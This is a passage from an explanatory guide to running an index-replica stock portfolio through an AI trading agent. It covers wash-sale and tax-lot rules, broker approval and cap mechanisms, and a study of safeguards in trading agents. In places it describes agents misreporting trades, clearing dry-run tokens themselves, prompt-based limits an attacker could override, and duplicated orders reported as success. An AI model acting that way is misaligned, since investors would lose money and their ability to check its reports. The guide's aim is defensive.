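| 4 from the 2024 lot (first in, first out) | 680 dollars | 1,000 dollars | Gain of 320 dollars |
| 4 from the 2026 lot (chosen specifically) | 1,060 dollars | 1,000 dollars | Loss of 60 dollars |

Either way, the investor keeps 20 shares and the replica follows the index equally well. At an illustrative tax rate of 15%, the first choice costs 48 dollars in tax, more than a year's fee for the cheapest index fund. Part of the second choice's advantage is only a delay in tax, because the remaining shares then have a basis 380 dollars lower.

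Selling the lot with the highest purchase price can lead to more tax than selling a cheaper one. The US Internal Revenue Service's *Instructions for Form 8949* (2025) separate short-term gains, on shares held for a year or less, from long-term gains, which are usually taxed at a lower rate. If those rates are 35% and 15%, the tax is $17.50 on a short-term gain of $50 and $10.50 on a long-term gain of $70. The holding period starts on the day after the purchase, so shares bought on 10 March 2026 become long-term on 11 March 2027. At the same rates, an agent that sold them one day earlier at a gain of $1,000 would add $200 to the tax bill.

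### When the order names no lot

According to the IRS's *Publication 550*, the oldest shares count as sold unless the investor tells the broker at the time of the sale which shares to sell and gets written confirmation within a reasonable time. The Apple order described earlier named no lot, so the lot sold depends on any standing instruction on the account, such as "highest cost first". Without one, the default is first in, first out.

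An agent can choose which tax lot to sell only if the broker's order tool has an input for it, which the user can check in the tool's schema. Otherwise the user has to set a standing instruction with the broker or pick the lots by hand before the trade settles, normally one business day after the sale.

A model could also write "I sold the August shares" after sending an order that had no way to specify which shares to sell. Its chat log would be poor evidence because the confirmation has to come from the broker. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Taxpayer Could Not Prove He Had Informed Broker to Use Other Than FIFO Cost Basis for Shares Sold* describes a 2017 Tax Court case, Turan v. Commissioner, about a frequent trader who also held one stock as a long-term investment. He could not prove that he had told his broker to use a method other than first in, first out.

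### A wash sale in numbers

A wash sale occurs when an investor sells a security at a loss and buys the same or a "substantially identical" one within 30 days before or after the sale. The investor cannot deduct the loss on the shares replaced.

Suppose the investor bought 10 shares of a company at 80 dollars and sells them at 50, for a loss of 300 dollars, or 30 a share. The company is still in the index, so the portfolio now holds less of it than the order formula's target. Twelve days later, the next rebalancing buys back 4 shares at 52 dollars.

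1. **Match the shares.** The 4 new shares replace 4 of the 10 sold.
2. **Split the loss.** 4 × 30 = 120 dollars are disallowed, and the investor can deduct the other 180.
3. **Adjust the new lot.** The 120 dollars are added to the purchase price of 208, giving a basis of 328 dollars, or 82 a share.

An investor who later sells the 4 shares at 60 dollars has a loss of 88 dollars instead of a gain of 32. The investor therefore gets the deduction later than planned but doesn't lose it. The holding period of the new shares also includes the time the investor held the old ones.

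The wash-sale window also covers purchases made before the sale, so banning repurchases afterwards is not enough. In one IRS example, an investor who owns 100 shares buys 75 more in December, then sells the original 100 on 3 January at a loss of 1,000 dollars. Because of the December purchase, the rule disallows 750 dollars of that loss. An agent can trigger the same rule if it tops up a stock in one rebalancing and harvests a loss on its older shares in the next.

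### Buying back after a mistaken sale

Suppose the agent misreads an instruction, sells all 24 Apple shares at $250 each, notices the error and buys them back a minute later at the same price. The holdings are the same as before, so comparing them with the index would not reveal the mistake.

The sale of the 14 older shares still produced a gain of 1,120 dollars. The 10 newer shares produced a loss of 150 dollars, but the repurchase makes that part a wash sale, and the IRS does not let a wash-sale loss offset gains on identical shares sold the same day. The investor therefore owes 15% of the full 1,120 dollars, or 168 dollars.

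The repurchased shares have a higher basis, so a later sale will produce less gain. But the tax is due now, and 14 of the shares start a new holding period. A limit on the dollar value of each sale, enforced before submission, would stop the Apple order. Once the order has executed, the agent can't cancel the gain by sending another one.

### When the loss is gone for good

The result is worse if the repurchase happens in an individual retirement account (IRA), a tax-advantaged US account. In Revenue Ruling 2008-5, an investor sells 100 shares with a basis of $1,000 for $600, and the investor's IRA buys 100 shares of the same company the next day. The ruling disallows the $400 loss and does not increase the basis in the IRA. The same applies to a Roth IRA, whose qualifying withdrawals are tax-free.

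If the 4 shares in the earlier example are repurchased in an IRA, the $120 loss can never be deducted, which forfeits $42 of tax relief at a 35% rate. Repurchasing all 10 shares there would forfeit $105 of relief.

The ruling's legal basis is debatable. *Related-Party Wash Sale Transactions* (Tompkins and Dyor, 2022) points out that it relies on an old case about a trust whose income was already taxable to the person who set it up. The ruling doesn't explain why an investor and a tax-exempt IRA should count as the same taxpayer. That could matter in a court case over a large loss, but for a loss of $120, avoiding the purchase is far cheaper than disputing the ruling.

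### Purchases in other accounts

The wash sale rule applies across a taxpayer's accounts. Brokers must report a wash sale on Form 1099-B, which they send to the investor and the IRS, only when the sale and the purchase took place in the same account and the two securities have the same CUSIP number, a nine-character identifier. *Watch Out for Wash Sales* (Adams, 2024), a Charles Schwab guide, tells customers that they are responsible for tracking the rest. An agent authorised for only one account cannot see trades in the others that could trigger a wash sale.

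| Where the 4 shares are bought back | What happens to the 120 dollars | On the selling broker's form? |
|---|---|---|
| Same taxable account | Added to the new shares' basis | Yes |
| The investor's taxable account elsewhere | Added to the new shares' basis | Normally no |
| The investor's IRA | Lost | Normally no |
| A spouse's account | Disallowed under IRS guidance, but disputed | Normally no |

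The IRS's *Publication 550* (2023), which is not the latest edition, counts a purchase by a spouse or a corporation the investor controls as a wash sale. Tompkins and Dyor disagree. The statute refers only to "the taxpayer", and courts in the 1930s generally refused to extend it to relatives unless the seller really controlled the purchase, for example through an account for a relative who couldn't have afforded the trade.

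Spouses who share an agent may also lose a deduction when one sells a stock at a loss and the other buys it. In McWilliams v. Commissioner, a husband had a broker sell stock for one spouse and buy the same number of shares for the other at nearly the same price, to create tax losses. The Supreme Court disallowed the losses under a rule, separate from the wash sale rule, against deducting losses on sales between related people. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule D (Form 1040)* (2025), that rule still covers indirect sales within a family. An agent that manages both spouses' portfolios could make much the same pair of trades unplanned, by selling a stock at a loss in one portfolio while buying it to fill a gap in the other.

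Automatic purchases are easier to overlook because nobody decides to make them. Adams gives the example of an investor who sells part of a position at a loss and then has dividends reinvested in the rest. The amounts are usually small. If the 4 remaining shares pay 20 cents each and the broker reinvests the 80 cents at 50 dollars a share, the investor buys 0.016 of a share. If the loss was 30 dollars a share, the wash sale rule disallows 48 cents of it. The paperwork is the nuisance, because 500 stocks paying quarterly dividends can generate 2,000 such purchases a year. Turning reinvestment off and keeping the cash for the next rebalancing avoids this.

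A monthly purchase of an S&P 500 fund in a retirement plan is less likely to trigger a wash sale. The fund is a different security from any one of the stocks in it, but whether the two are substantially identical is a matter of judgment, and no published safe harbour covers it. A second replica portfolio in an IRA is a much greater risk because it buys the same 500 stocks.

If a purchase elsewhere triggers the rule, the investor has to make the correction on the tax return. In the example, the broker's form shows the full loss of 300 dollars. The investor reports proceeds of 500 dollars and a basis of 800 on Form 8949, then enters code W and an adjustment of 120, which leaves a loss of 180. Tax software that only imports the broker's figures would overstate the loss.

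### Harvesting losses against following the index

The instructions "keep my portfolio matched to the index" and "harvest my losses" conflict. After the agent sells a stock to harvest a loss, that stock is below its target, and matching the index means buying it back at once. A rule that puts spare cash into the stock furthest below its target makes this worse, because that will often be the stock just sold.

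Wealthfront resolves the conflict by buying a replacement stock. Its program may sell Coca-Cola at a loss, buy PepsiCo with the proceeds and switch back after at least 31 days, and it has a constraint against trading stocks inside the wash-sale window. A user's agent copying this method also needs to check whether the user sold PepsiCo at a loss in the previous 30 days, because buying it can cause that loss to be disallowed. It also needs to check whether the replacement has risen before switching back, because selling it would then produce a short-term gain.

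The cost to tracking depends on how the harvest is spread. Suppose Apple is worth 6,000 dollars and has a loss of 600, which would save 210 dollars of tax at 35%. If the investor sells all of it and spreads the money over the rest of the index for 31 days, the typical gap from the index is:

6,000 × 30% × √(31/365) ≈ 520 dollars

The 30% is the same illustrative volatility as before. The gap can be a gain or a loss, but it is more than twice the tax saving. Harvesting 75 stocks worth 80 dollars each, with the same percentage loss, also saves 210 dollars. If their gaps are independent, they largely cancel out and leave a typical gap of about 60 dollars. The real gap would be larger because companies in the same industry tend to move together. Even so, many small harvests move the replica away from the index much less than one large harvest does.

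Wealthfront warns that deposits less than 30 days apart can also reduce tax-loss harvesting, because each deposit creates new lots that may turn a sale of older ones into a wash sale. An investor who wants to harvest losses may do better to add money every two months than every two weeks.

### What a lot ledger can catch

Ordinary software can apply most of the wash-sale rule if it keeps a ledger outside the model, listing every lot with its date, quantity, basis and any sale. The program can then run these checks before any order goes out:

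- **Purchases.** Refuse to buy a stock sold at a loss in the previous 30 calendar days. After a sale on 4 December, the first permitted day is 4 January, and the change of tax year makes no difference.
- **Loss sales.** Look for purchases of the same stock in the previous 30 days, including reinvested dividends, and show the user how much of the loss they would disallow.
- **Symbols.** Follow a company through a change of ticker, so that a repurchase under the new symbol doesn't pass as a different stock.
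- **Corporate events.** Hold back any loss sale after a split or spin-off until the basis has been updated.

Without the last check, the agent can sell a stock to claim a loss that doesn't exist. Suppose the investor paid 180 dollars for Honeywell stock, which was worth 200 when half its value moved into Honeywell Aerospace. Each holding is now worth 100 dollars and has a basis of about 90. If the ledger still assigns the whole 180 to the parent, it shows an 80-dollar loss, and an agent looking for losses would sell and realize a gain of about 10 dollars instead. The company doing the spin-off should send shareholders the figures for dividing the basis.

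Software can check for wash sales only in the accounts it has data for. Wealthfront coordinates trades between its own S&P 500 and Nasdaq-100 portfolios, but it relies on clients to list the stocks they trade elsewhere. It then stops buying and selling those stocks. An agent's user has to supply the same information, including automatic purchases and a spouse's trades.

Some cases also require judging whether two securities are "substantially identical", a term that neither Congress nor the IRS has defined, according to Kiplinger's *The Wash Sale Rule*. Under IRS guidance, shares of different companies ordinarily aren't substantially identical, so PepsiCo is a reasonable substitute for Coca-Cola. Replacing Alphabet's GOOGL shares with its GOOG shares is much riskier. An agent might choose that pair because their prices move almost together, and the broker's form wouldn't flag the swap because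 the two classes have different CUSIP numbers. It is safer to have the agent treat them as one stock.

Which lots to sell also depends on the investor's tax position. Someone with 20,000 dollars of losses carried over from earlier years, and no other gains, can sell the old Apple lot and owe no tax this year on its 320-dollar gain. Harvesting more losses would help that investor little, since deducting the existing ones at 3,000 dollars a year already takes almost seven years. The brokerage account may not show any of this, so the agent needs last year's tax return or an answer from the investor.

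## What each broker lets the agent do

A wrong order can lose money only once it is sent to the market. Some brokers let only the customer send orders, while others let the agent send them, sometimes under a dollar cap. These rules determine how much of the work of keeping a portfolio matched to an index an agent can do, and one set of rules prevents it from running a $100,000 replica of 500 stocks.

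### Who sends the order

*Best Brokers for Agentic Trading* (Inskip, 2026), a StockBrokers.com review, compared 14 brokers and tested the agent connections with funded accounts. Seven run their own MCP servers, all of which opened in 2026. None of the brokers charges for the connection.

The terms change quickly. All seven brokers changed what they offer between 31 July, when Inskip first published her guide, and 2 November. Interactive Brokers (2026) announced its connection to Claude on 1 June with the line "The Client Approves Every Trade", and less than five months later it added a mode in which the client does not have to approve each trade. The table below describes the terms in early November, so anyone about to connect an agent should check the broker's own pages first. It also includes Alpaca, which is not among Inskip's 14.

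| Connection | Who sends each order | What limits the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers, default mode | Customer | It can only write drafts |
| Webull, hosted server | Customer, by confirming it in Webull | Confirmation of every order |
| TradeStation | Agent, after the customer confirms | Confirmation of every order |
| Webull, local server | Agent | 10,000 dollars and 1,000 shares per order by default |
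| tastytrade | Agent | A dry run first, and 50,000 dollars per order by default |
| Robinhood | Agent, unless the customer turns on approvals | The money in a separate account |
| Moomoo | Agent, unless the customer turns on approvals | No separate account |
| Alpaca | Agent | No confirmation step in the official server |
| Interactive Brokers, Autonomous Trading | Agent | The cash in a separate partition |
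| Public, Agentic Brokerage | Public's agent, after one approval of the strategy | No cap that the customer can set |

Webull and Interactive Brokers appear twice because their rules depend on how the agent connects. A Webull customer who switches from the hosted server to the local one loses the confirmation step, even though the account is the same.

### Approving every order

In Interactive Brokers' default mode, the agent writes an instruction, which Interactive Brokers promises will never turn into an order automatically. When Inskip tried this with an options trade, Claude's instruction appeared in a separate tab from her working orders and would have expired after seven days. She could reject it or open it as an order ticket, change the price or quantity, and send it. Claude had set a limit price slightly above the one it used in its analysis, which a reviewer could still correct before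 sending the order.

TradeStation also requires the customer to confirm every order, but its connection works only with Claude and ChatGPT. Webull's hosted server has held each order for confirmation since 29 September.

Approving each order works well for maintaining a replica but badly for building one. The first purchase would need about 500 confirmations. At 15 seconds each, that takes just over two hours, and the limit prices in the later drafts may be out of date by the time the investor reaches them. The December index change needs only four orders, which take about a minute to approve.

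A single approval for a whole list of orders would remove the problem. One of Interactive Brokers' sample requests is for equal-sized purchases of several stocks at once, but the customer still has to submit each order. Equal-sized purchases would also be wrong for an index that weights companies by market value.

The investor also needs to see the target for each order. A ticket to buy 16 shares at 50 dollars looks routine even if the target was 1.6, because the ticket doesn't show the target. If the program that calculates the orders also prints a list of targets, the investor can easily check each ticket against it before approving.

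The agent must also be able to order fractional shares. Interactive Brokers (2023) lets customers buy fractions of certain stocks in ordinary accounts. An investor can check whether the agent's draft orders accept fractions of a share by trying one small order before asking for 500.

### Letting the agent send orders

Webull's local server runs on the customer's computer and starts in a sandbox, a test environment without real money. In live trading, it rejects any order above 10,000 dollars or 1,000 shares unless the customer changes those limits. Webull recommends that the agent preview each order but doesn't require it.

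The default cap is too high to protect this replica. It would allow the accidental sale of all 24 shares of Apple, the largest holding in the example at 6,000 dollars, and the 4,500-dollar purchase caused by a misread stock split. The user can reduce the risk by changing the cap to suit each task. The first purchase needs a limit a little above 6,000 dollars. For a routine rebalancing, which might need only a few hundred dollars, a 500-dollar cap would stop both mistakes.

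Webull also lets the user restrict trading to a list of chosen symbols. For a portfolio that replicates an index, the list has to contain the index's current members and any former members still in the account. If the user copied the list only from the day's index file, the server would reject an order to sell Conagra after the company left the index.

Moomoo's agent trades in the customer's main account, and customers choose whether it needs their approval. Moomoo's hosted server takes the fewest steps to connect of any that Inskip tested, which makes setup easier but doesn't affect safety afterwards.

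Alpaca leaves the most to the user, who has to supply their own checks on orders. In *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined how Alpaca's official server places options orders and found no confirmation token, preview tool or dry run in the code. The server accepts fractional quantities of stock, such as an order to sell 1.2 Apple shares, so it can handle the full replica.

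AI applications can add their own permission step. In Claude Desktop, a user can set each of a broker's tools to run without approval, require approval every time, or stay off. The application enforces that setting, so the model can't override it. But a user who tires of approving each request can turn the prompts off, and if the broker doesn't require confirmation either, the agent could then trade without any human check.

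### tastytrade's dry run

tastytrade, a US broker popular with options traders, has the most thorough automatic order checks of the seven brokers, in Inskip's judgement. Customers download the server's code and run it themselves. tastytrade's *MCP Server* describes how an order goes through:

1. The agent sends the complete order to a dry-run tool, for example a purchase of 4 shares at no more than 50 dollars.
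2. The server returns a preview and a token, a code that works once and expires after 60 seconds.
3. The server links the token to a hash of the order, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail of the order changes.
4. The agent sends the order again with the token. If the fingerprint matches, the order can go ahead. If the agent has changed 4 shares to 40, the server refuses.

The server also checks the quantity against the account's size limits and does not send orders to a frozen account. By default, it caps an order's effect on buying power, the money available for purchases, at 50,000 dollars. That is half the replica's value and more than eight times its largest holding, so this default needs lowering too.

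The dry run catches an order that changes between the preview and the submission, but not one that was wrong from the start. If the agent calculates 16 shares when the target is 1.6, it previews 16, receives a token for 16 and submits 16. It can ignore whatever the preview shows.

No person has to take part, because the agent that requests the token also uses it. tastytrade's material could suggest otherwise to a customer. Its launch announcement said that placing or changing an order needs "a separate confirmation before it is sent". Its *Agent Quickstart*, a guide for developers, says that live trading requires explicit human approval, then suggests the MCP server for autonomous use. The server enforces only the token. Inskip notes that tastytrade also states plainly that the token isn't human approval.

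A user can require human approval by having the AI application ask before every call to the order tool. The person then has 60 seconds to check and approve the order before the token expires. If they take longer, the agent has to start again with a new dry run.

For the same reason, an investor can't do 500 dry runs, take time to study the results and then release the orders. The agent would have to repeat the dry runs after the investor approved the list. The new tokens would prove that each order matched its second preview, but not that it matched the list the investor approved. The investor's own software would have to save the approved list and refuse any order that differs from it.

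The first purchase takes 1,000 calls, two for each stock. If the model makes one call every three seconds, the purchase takes 50 minutes, and prices will move in that time. A script would be much faster, since the server's overall limit is 50 requests a second, though tastytrade sets lower limits for particular kinds of request.

Two of the server's tools cancel orders, and neither requires a dry run or a token. A mistaken cancellation during rebalancing could stop the purchases after the sales have gone through, leaving the investor with cash instead of stock.

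The server connects to real accounts unless the user chooses the sandbox. tastytrade says it didn't make the sandbox the default because it can't supply price quotes, so users would soon have switched it off. An investor can rehearse the first purchase in the sandbox with prices from another source, but not the rebalancing a week later, because the sandbox clears all positions every 24 hours. Every order result includes the environment, so the record shows whether a trade was real. A separate read-only setting blocks all the tools that place or cancel orders, but the agent can still read the holdings and prepare an order list.

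### Interactive Brokers' Autonomous Trading

Interactive Brokers (2026) introduced Autonomous Trading on 21 October. The agent sends orders without approval, but only inside an AI Partition, a separate section of the customer's account. Interactive Brokers and Inskip give these terms:

- **Account:** The customer needs an individual account without margin. Joint, retirement and adviser-managed accounts don't qualify, and neither does the commission-free Lite account.
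- **Trial period:** The customer first has to approve and execute at least ten of the agent's trades over two weeks, each worth 100 dollars or more.
- **Money:** The customer moves cash into the partition, up to a limit. Existing shares can't move in.
- **Orders:** The agent can trade eligible stocks and stock options, with orders that expire at the end of the day. It can't borrow, sell short, or buy fractional shares or penny stocks.

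This design limits the damage from some of the worst mistakes. An agent that received only 300 of the 500 positions, as in the earlier example, could not run up a $40,000 debt, because the partition can't borrow. It would stop when it ran out of cash, and the money outside the partition would be safe.

The partition can't hold the example replica, however, because a full copy of the S&P 500 in whole shares takes about 10 million dollars.

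An investor who already owns a replica can't move the shares into the partition, and would have to sell them, transfer the cash and buy again. If the replica had gained 20,000 dollars, the sale would cost 3,000 dollars in tax at an illustrative rate of 15%, which equals a hundred years of fees at the cheapest index fund's 30 dollars a year.

The Dow Jones Industrial Average would work in whole shares, since holding one share of each of its 30 companies replicates it exactly. A sample of the largest S&P 500 companies would also work, but with a larger tracking error.

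The trial period suits someone building a portfolio better than someone maintaining one. Buying shares in the ten largest companies would be enough to qualify. An investor who already holds the replica might go months without making ten trades in any two-week period, since most index changes need only two or four orders, many of them for less than 100 dollars. Trading just to qualify could trigger taxes. Interactive Brokers plans to offer an eligibility test as an alternative. Completing ten approved trades does not necessarily show that an agent is reliable.

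One of the company's sample requests for this mode has the agent close any stock position that falls 15% below its purchase price. This would damage a replica, because the next rebalancing would buy the stock back, which is a wash sale if it happens within 30 days. The selling and rebuying would repeat for as long as stocks kept falling.

Unfilled orders expire at the close, so the agent has to check what didn't fill and order it again the next day. The customer can withdraw the agent's access at any time, but this doesn't cancel pending orders.

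The disclosures on Interactive Brokers' page warn that linking an AI provider, including an agent that works through a web browser, gives it "full control of your account, without any controls or limits". This doesn't match the partition described higher up on the page, but it does fit an agent that operates the broker's website in a logged-in browser. Such an agent doesn't go through the MCP server, so the limits on the server's tools wouldn't apply to it. An investor who wants the partition's protection would need to connect the agent only through the official server.

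Interactive Brokers lists the mode as planned for eligible clients of its US, Australian, Irish and Singaporean companies. Inskip advises customers to check that it appears in their account before making plans around it.

### Robinhood's separate account

Robinhood lets an external agent trade only in an account that the customer opens for it. The agent can't place orders in the customer's main account or retirement account, so a bad trade can lose only what is in the agent's account.

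Putting more of the replica in the agent's account lets the agent rebalance more of it but weakens that protection. If the investor puts in all 100,000 dollars, the agent could lose the whole replica. If the investor puts in 10,000 dollars and keeps 90,000 in the main account, the agent can rebalance only a tenth of the portfolio. When a company leaves the index, the agent sells its tenth of the holding and the investor has to sell the rest by hand.

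Splitting a portfolio across accounts can also lead the agent to calculate the wrong orders. The agent can read every Robinhood account the customer has, including all positions and past orders. If it finds 24 Apple shares in total and calculates that it should sell 4, it can't, because its own account holds only 2.4. The program has to calculate orders for the agent's account using only the holdings in that account.

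Inskip treats the wide read access as a drawback, and it is one for privacy. But it helps with tax, because an agent that can see a loss sale in the main account can avoid causing a wash sale with a purchase in its own account.

Robinhood has added a setting that has the agent propose trades and the customer place them. The setting is off by default for external agents, and not every customer has it yet. Robinhood does not enforce a cap on order size or a list of permitted symbols. A review tool simulates an order and shows warnings, but whether the customer must approve the order depends on the setting.

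Robinhood also has a built-in agent in its mobile app. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported on 29 September that customers can choose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. According to Inskip, the rollout was still under way in November. This agent also trades in a separate account, with approvals on by default. Conversations with it use prepaid tokens, and discussing a list of 500 positions would use them up far faster than asking about a single stock.

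### One approval for a whole strategy

Public, a US broker that also sells a managed replica, lets agents trade in two ways. Its MCP server lets an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT place orders during a conversation. In its Agentic Brokerage, the customer describes a strategy in ordinary language and confirms it once. Public's agent then carries it out on a schedule or when a condition is met.

Public's setup comes closest to accepting the single instruction "keep my portfolio matched to the index", but it also removes most chances to catch a mistake. According to Inskip, Public states that it won't alert the customer before a transaction or wait for confirmation, and that nobody can reverse a trade once it has executed. The customer can't set a dollar cap or test the strategy in a paper account.

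A sensible order can become harmful when a strategy repeats it. Suppose the investor wants to sell 5% of the Apple holding once, but the agent records this as a monthly rule. After twelve monthly sales, the 24 shares have shrunk to about 13, and Apple makes up little more than half its proper weight. Each order would be small enough to pass an ordinary size limit, so the mistake shows only when someone compares the holdings with the index.

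Public has let customers open a dedicated account for agent trading since 15 October. Unlike Robinhood, it doesn't require one, and it doesn't say whether a customer can limit an MCP connection to that account. Its Agentic Brokerage disclosure lists money transfers among the actions the agent can take, so a customer should check that permission before turning on a strategy.

Public's Generated Assets feature turns a theme into an index the customer can buy. Because the index is new, the feature doesn't help customers copy an existing one. Inskip found that the feature's performance comparisons don't fully include dividends, which can mislead an investor in the same way as comparing a replica with the price version of the S&P 500.

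### Schwab's pilot and the brokers without a server

Charles Schwab had no MCP server open to its customers in early November. It outlined a limited pilot on 15 October, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026). Traders in the pilot can connect one AI model. Schwab keeps control of the login and bars the model from moving clients' money. It plans to add more clients and models in the coming months. Inskip reports that Schwab's chief executive described the planned uses as checking balances and doing research. Schwab hasn't announced a launch date.

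A ban on moving money protects against theft, but an agent with permission to trade can still do expensive damage. The accidental sale of the Apple shares, for example, cost 168 dollars in tax.

Schwab customers can already connect an agent through programs that outside developers have built on the broker's official API, though Schwab hasn't approved any of them. Wang and Saxena looked at one, schwab-mcp, which asks a person to approve orders but has a documented setting that turns this off. Anyone using such a program should find out who maintains it and which settings are on, because a program that asks for approval at first may not always do so.

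Fidelity, Merrill Edge and Ally Invest have no public API that an AI tool can use. An investor with an index portfolio there can still give an agent a file of the holdings, have it prepare the order list, and then enter the trades by hand. When an index change requires two or four orders, entering them by hand adds very little work.

### Safeguards in options-trading agents

Wang and Saxena, computer scientists at Texas A&M University, carried out the broadest check of these safeguards so far. They studied agents that trade options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price by a certain date. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 215 relevant projects, more than half of which had appeared in the two weeks around one programming contest. They scored 26 systems in detail: 8 interfaces from brokers and trading platforms, 2 academic designs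 and 16 open-source projects.

Each system's code and documentation were checked for 18 safeguards. A safeguard received full marks only if something outside the model enforced it. An instruction in the prompt earned partial marks at most, since an attacker who can write text that the model reads may be able to override it.

Of the 26 systems, 17 could execute trades with no mandatory human step. Ten of these had no checkpoint. The other seven, including tastytrade and Robinhood, had one that the agent could clear by itself, that was off by default, or that a documented setting removed. Wang and Saxena scored Interactive Brokers as requiring approval, but they did so before it introduced Autonomous Trading. They judge each system by its most permissive documented setting, so Interactive Brokers would now join the 17.

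Of the 22 systems that could place orders, 10 enforced a limit outside the model on every order. That figure makes the field look safer than it is, partly because it counts mandatory human approval as a limit. Three of the eight broker interfaces met the standard, but Interactive Brokers and TradeStation did so by requiring a person to approve each order. Only tastytrade met it with an automatic limit.

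Second, Wang and Saxena picked nine of the open-source projects for their variety of design, and six of the ten systems that enforced a limit came from those nine. Of the 15 other systems that could place orders, 13 could trade without a mandatory human step and only four enforced a limit.

The scores come from public code and documents, and Wang and Saxena didn't attack any running system. One person scored the first systems, a language model helped score the rest, and no second person independently checked the results. Borderline scores could change, but the large gap between systems that can act alone and those with a firm limit probably wouldn't.

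Much of this also applies to a self-built index portfolio of stocks. A broker that lets an agent send an options order without approval will usually let it send a stock order without approval too. None of the 26 systems verified where its text came from or compared market data with an independent source. An agent managing an index portfolio with the same weakness would accept a wrong price or an outdated index weight from any source.

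Order limits can differ between stocks and options at the same broker. Webull's server contains code for its dollar and share limits, but Wang and Saxena found that neither of the two routines that check options orders uses it. A stock investor can't tell from this whether the limits work for stocks, but can test them in a minute by ordering 1,001 shares in the sandbox and seeing whether the server refuses.

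The most alarming result is that 13 of the 26 systems could reach a loss with no upper limit when trading options, but this doesn't apply to buying stocks. An options trade often has two parts, one of which caps the loss on the other. In one example, the complete trade can lose at most $400, but without the protective part it can lose $9,900. With some other options, the loss has no limit. An investor who buys a stock can lose only what it cost, unless the agent sells short. In a margin account, the agent can do this by accident if it sells more shares than the investor owns. An account that permits neither borrowing nor short selling prevents this.

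Size limits are therefore more useful for a replica than for options. A 500-dollar cap on a stock purchase also caps the loss on that purchase at 500 dollars, while a cap on the size of an options order may leave the loss unlimited. Replica orders are also easier to check because a second program can calculate the one correct order, whereas an options agent has to choose a strike price, an expiry date and a structure, and sensible people could disagree about all of them.

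In alpaca-options-agent, a contest entry and one of the two systems with the most safeguards in the study, ordinary software selects and checks each trade, and the model can only decline it. The system ran on a paper account and had no followers on GitHub, so it is evidence that the design can be built, but not that it gets good results. A replica could borrow this design by having a program produce the order list and letting the model hold an order back, for example because a merger is about to close. If the model held back an order by mistake, the investor would miss a small trade until the next run.

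## Interrupted order lists, duplicate orders and lost records

A broker handles a rebalancing as a series of separate orders rather than as one job, and most of the safeguards described so far check those orders one at a time. Even if all 500 orders on a list are correct, the investor can end up with the wrong portfolio if the list stops halfway or part of it runs twice.

### Why lists stop halfway

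Brokers limit how many requests a customer's software can send. Alpaca applies its limits per account and counts requests through its MCP server toward them. Interactive Brokers caps requests for price history at 10 a second or 50 a minute, so a program that looks up 500 stocks one by one needs about ten minutes before it can send its first order. Software that goes over a limit usually gets error code 429. tastytrade's *Idempotency & retries* advises waiting longer after each failed attempt, randomly varying the wait, and giving up after a set number of tries.

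A formatting fault can cause a broker to reject a whole list of orders rather than just one. Alpaca accepts no more than two decimal places in a limit price of 1 dollar or more. If a program sets each limit 0.2% above the current price, a price of 83.17 dollars produces a limit of 83.33634, and Alpaca rejects nearly every order until someone adds rounding. Brokers also change their rules between rebalancings. Since 30 October 2026, Interactive Brokers' Client Portal Gateway, a program that connects customers' own software to the broker, has blocked orders for fractional shares.

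Accepted orders may fill only in part. Alpaca takes fractional orders only as day orders, so nearly every order for this replica expires at the 4 pm close in New York. If only 2.5 shares of a 4-share order have filled by then, Alpaca cancels the other 1.5. An ordinary order sent after the close waits for the next trading day. If an agent runs late and sends its orders after the close, then checks the account before the market opens, it will find no new shares and may send the same orders again.

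A lack of cash can also block purchases. At Alpaca, a sale increases buying power only when it executes, while a purchase order reduces buying power as soon as the broker accepts it. If the account has 200 dollars in cash and the agent submits 5,000 dollars of sales and 5,000 dollars of purchases together, the broker will reject all but about 200 dollars of the purchases until some sales fill.

In an account without margin, the purchases may also have to wait for the sales to settle. Brokers differ in how they let customers use the money before then. The program should therefore use the buying power the broker reports rather than adding up the sales itself.

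### Sales done, purchases missing

Suppose a 100,000-dollar portfolio has drifted slightly from its index over a year, and the agent has to sell 5,000 dollars of overweight stocks and buy 5,000 dollars of underweight ones. If it stops after the sales, the investor has 95,000 dollars in stocks and 5,000 in cash. If the index rises 2% before the agent resumes, the portfolio falls 100 dollars behind it, and if the index falls 2%, the portfolio ends up 100 dollars ahead. Either way, the investor owes tax on any gains from the sales.

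Splitting the list into batches reduces this risk. The program could sell 500 dollars of stock, wait for the sales to fill, spend the proceeds and then start the next batch. An interruption would then leave about 500 dollars in cash instead of 5,000. Batching takes longer, but that matters little for a portfolio that trades a few times a year.

The first purchase has no sales, but the sequence of the orders still affects how much money is left uninvested if the list is interrupted. If an alphabetical list stops after 312 of 500 stocks, the remaining 188 orders, at an average of 200 dollars each, leave about 37,600 dollars uninvested. Only 5,640 dollars remain if the list starts with the largest holdings and the last 188 average 30 dollars each.

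### The connection drops at order 312

Suppose the agent is working through the alphabetical list and the connection drops before it receives a reply to order 312. The agent gets the same error whether the order never reached the broker or the broker accepted it and the reply got lost. If the agent has saved the previous 311 replies, only one order is in doubt. If the session crashed and those replies were lost too, the agent may be unable to tell whether any of the orders arrived.

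If the agent then restarts the list from the top, it will attempt all 500 purchases, because it calculated the list when the account held only cash. The table shows the result if each holding is worth 200 dollars and order 312 did arrive.

| | Stocks at double weight | Stocks at the right weight | Missing stocks | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the connection drops | 0 | 312 | 188 | 37,600 dollars |
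| After a restart without margin | 188 | 124 | 188 | 0 |
| After a restart with margin | 312 | 188 | 0 | 62,400 dollars of debt |

Without margin, the duplicate orders use up the cash meant for the missing stocks, and the broker rejects the remaining orders. With margin, the agent can complete the list and report success while the investor owes the broker $62,400. If stocks fall 1% before anyone notices, the duplicate shares lose $624. The investor may not be able to deduct that loss right away after selling them, because they bought the same stocks earlier that day and the wash sale rule may apply.

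Repeating a sale can also increase the tax bill. If the agent repeats an order to sell 4 of the oldest Apple shares, the second sale adds 48 dollars in tax. Alpaca reserves the shares in an open sell order, so it would reject a second order to sell all 24 shares while the first was still open, but it would accept a second order to sell 4 of the 24.

### How brokers treat a repeated identifier

An order identifier can prevent duplicates only if the retry carries the same identifier as the original. The program should build the identifier from fixed facts, for example `2026-12-07-AAPL-buy-1`, and save it before sending the order. A retry will carry a different identifier if the program leaves the field blank and Alpaca generates one, or if the model makes up a new one for each attempt.

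| Broker | Identifier | If a second order carries the same one | Protection through the MCP server |
|---|---|---|---|
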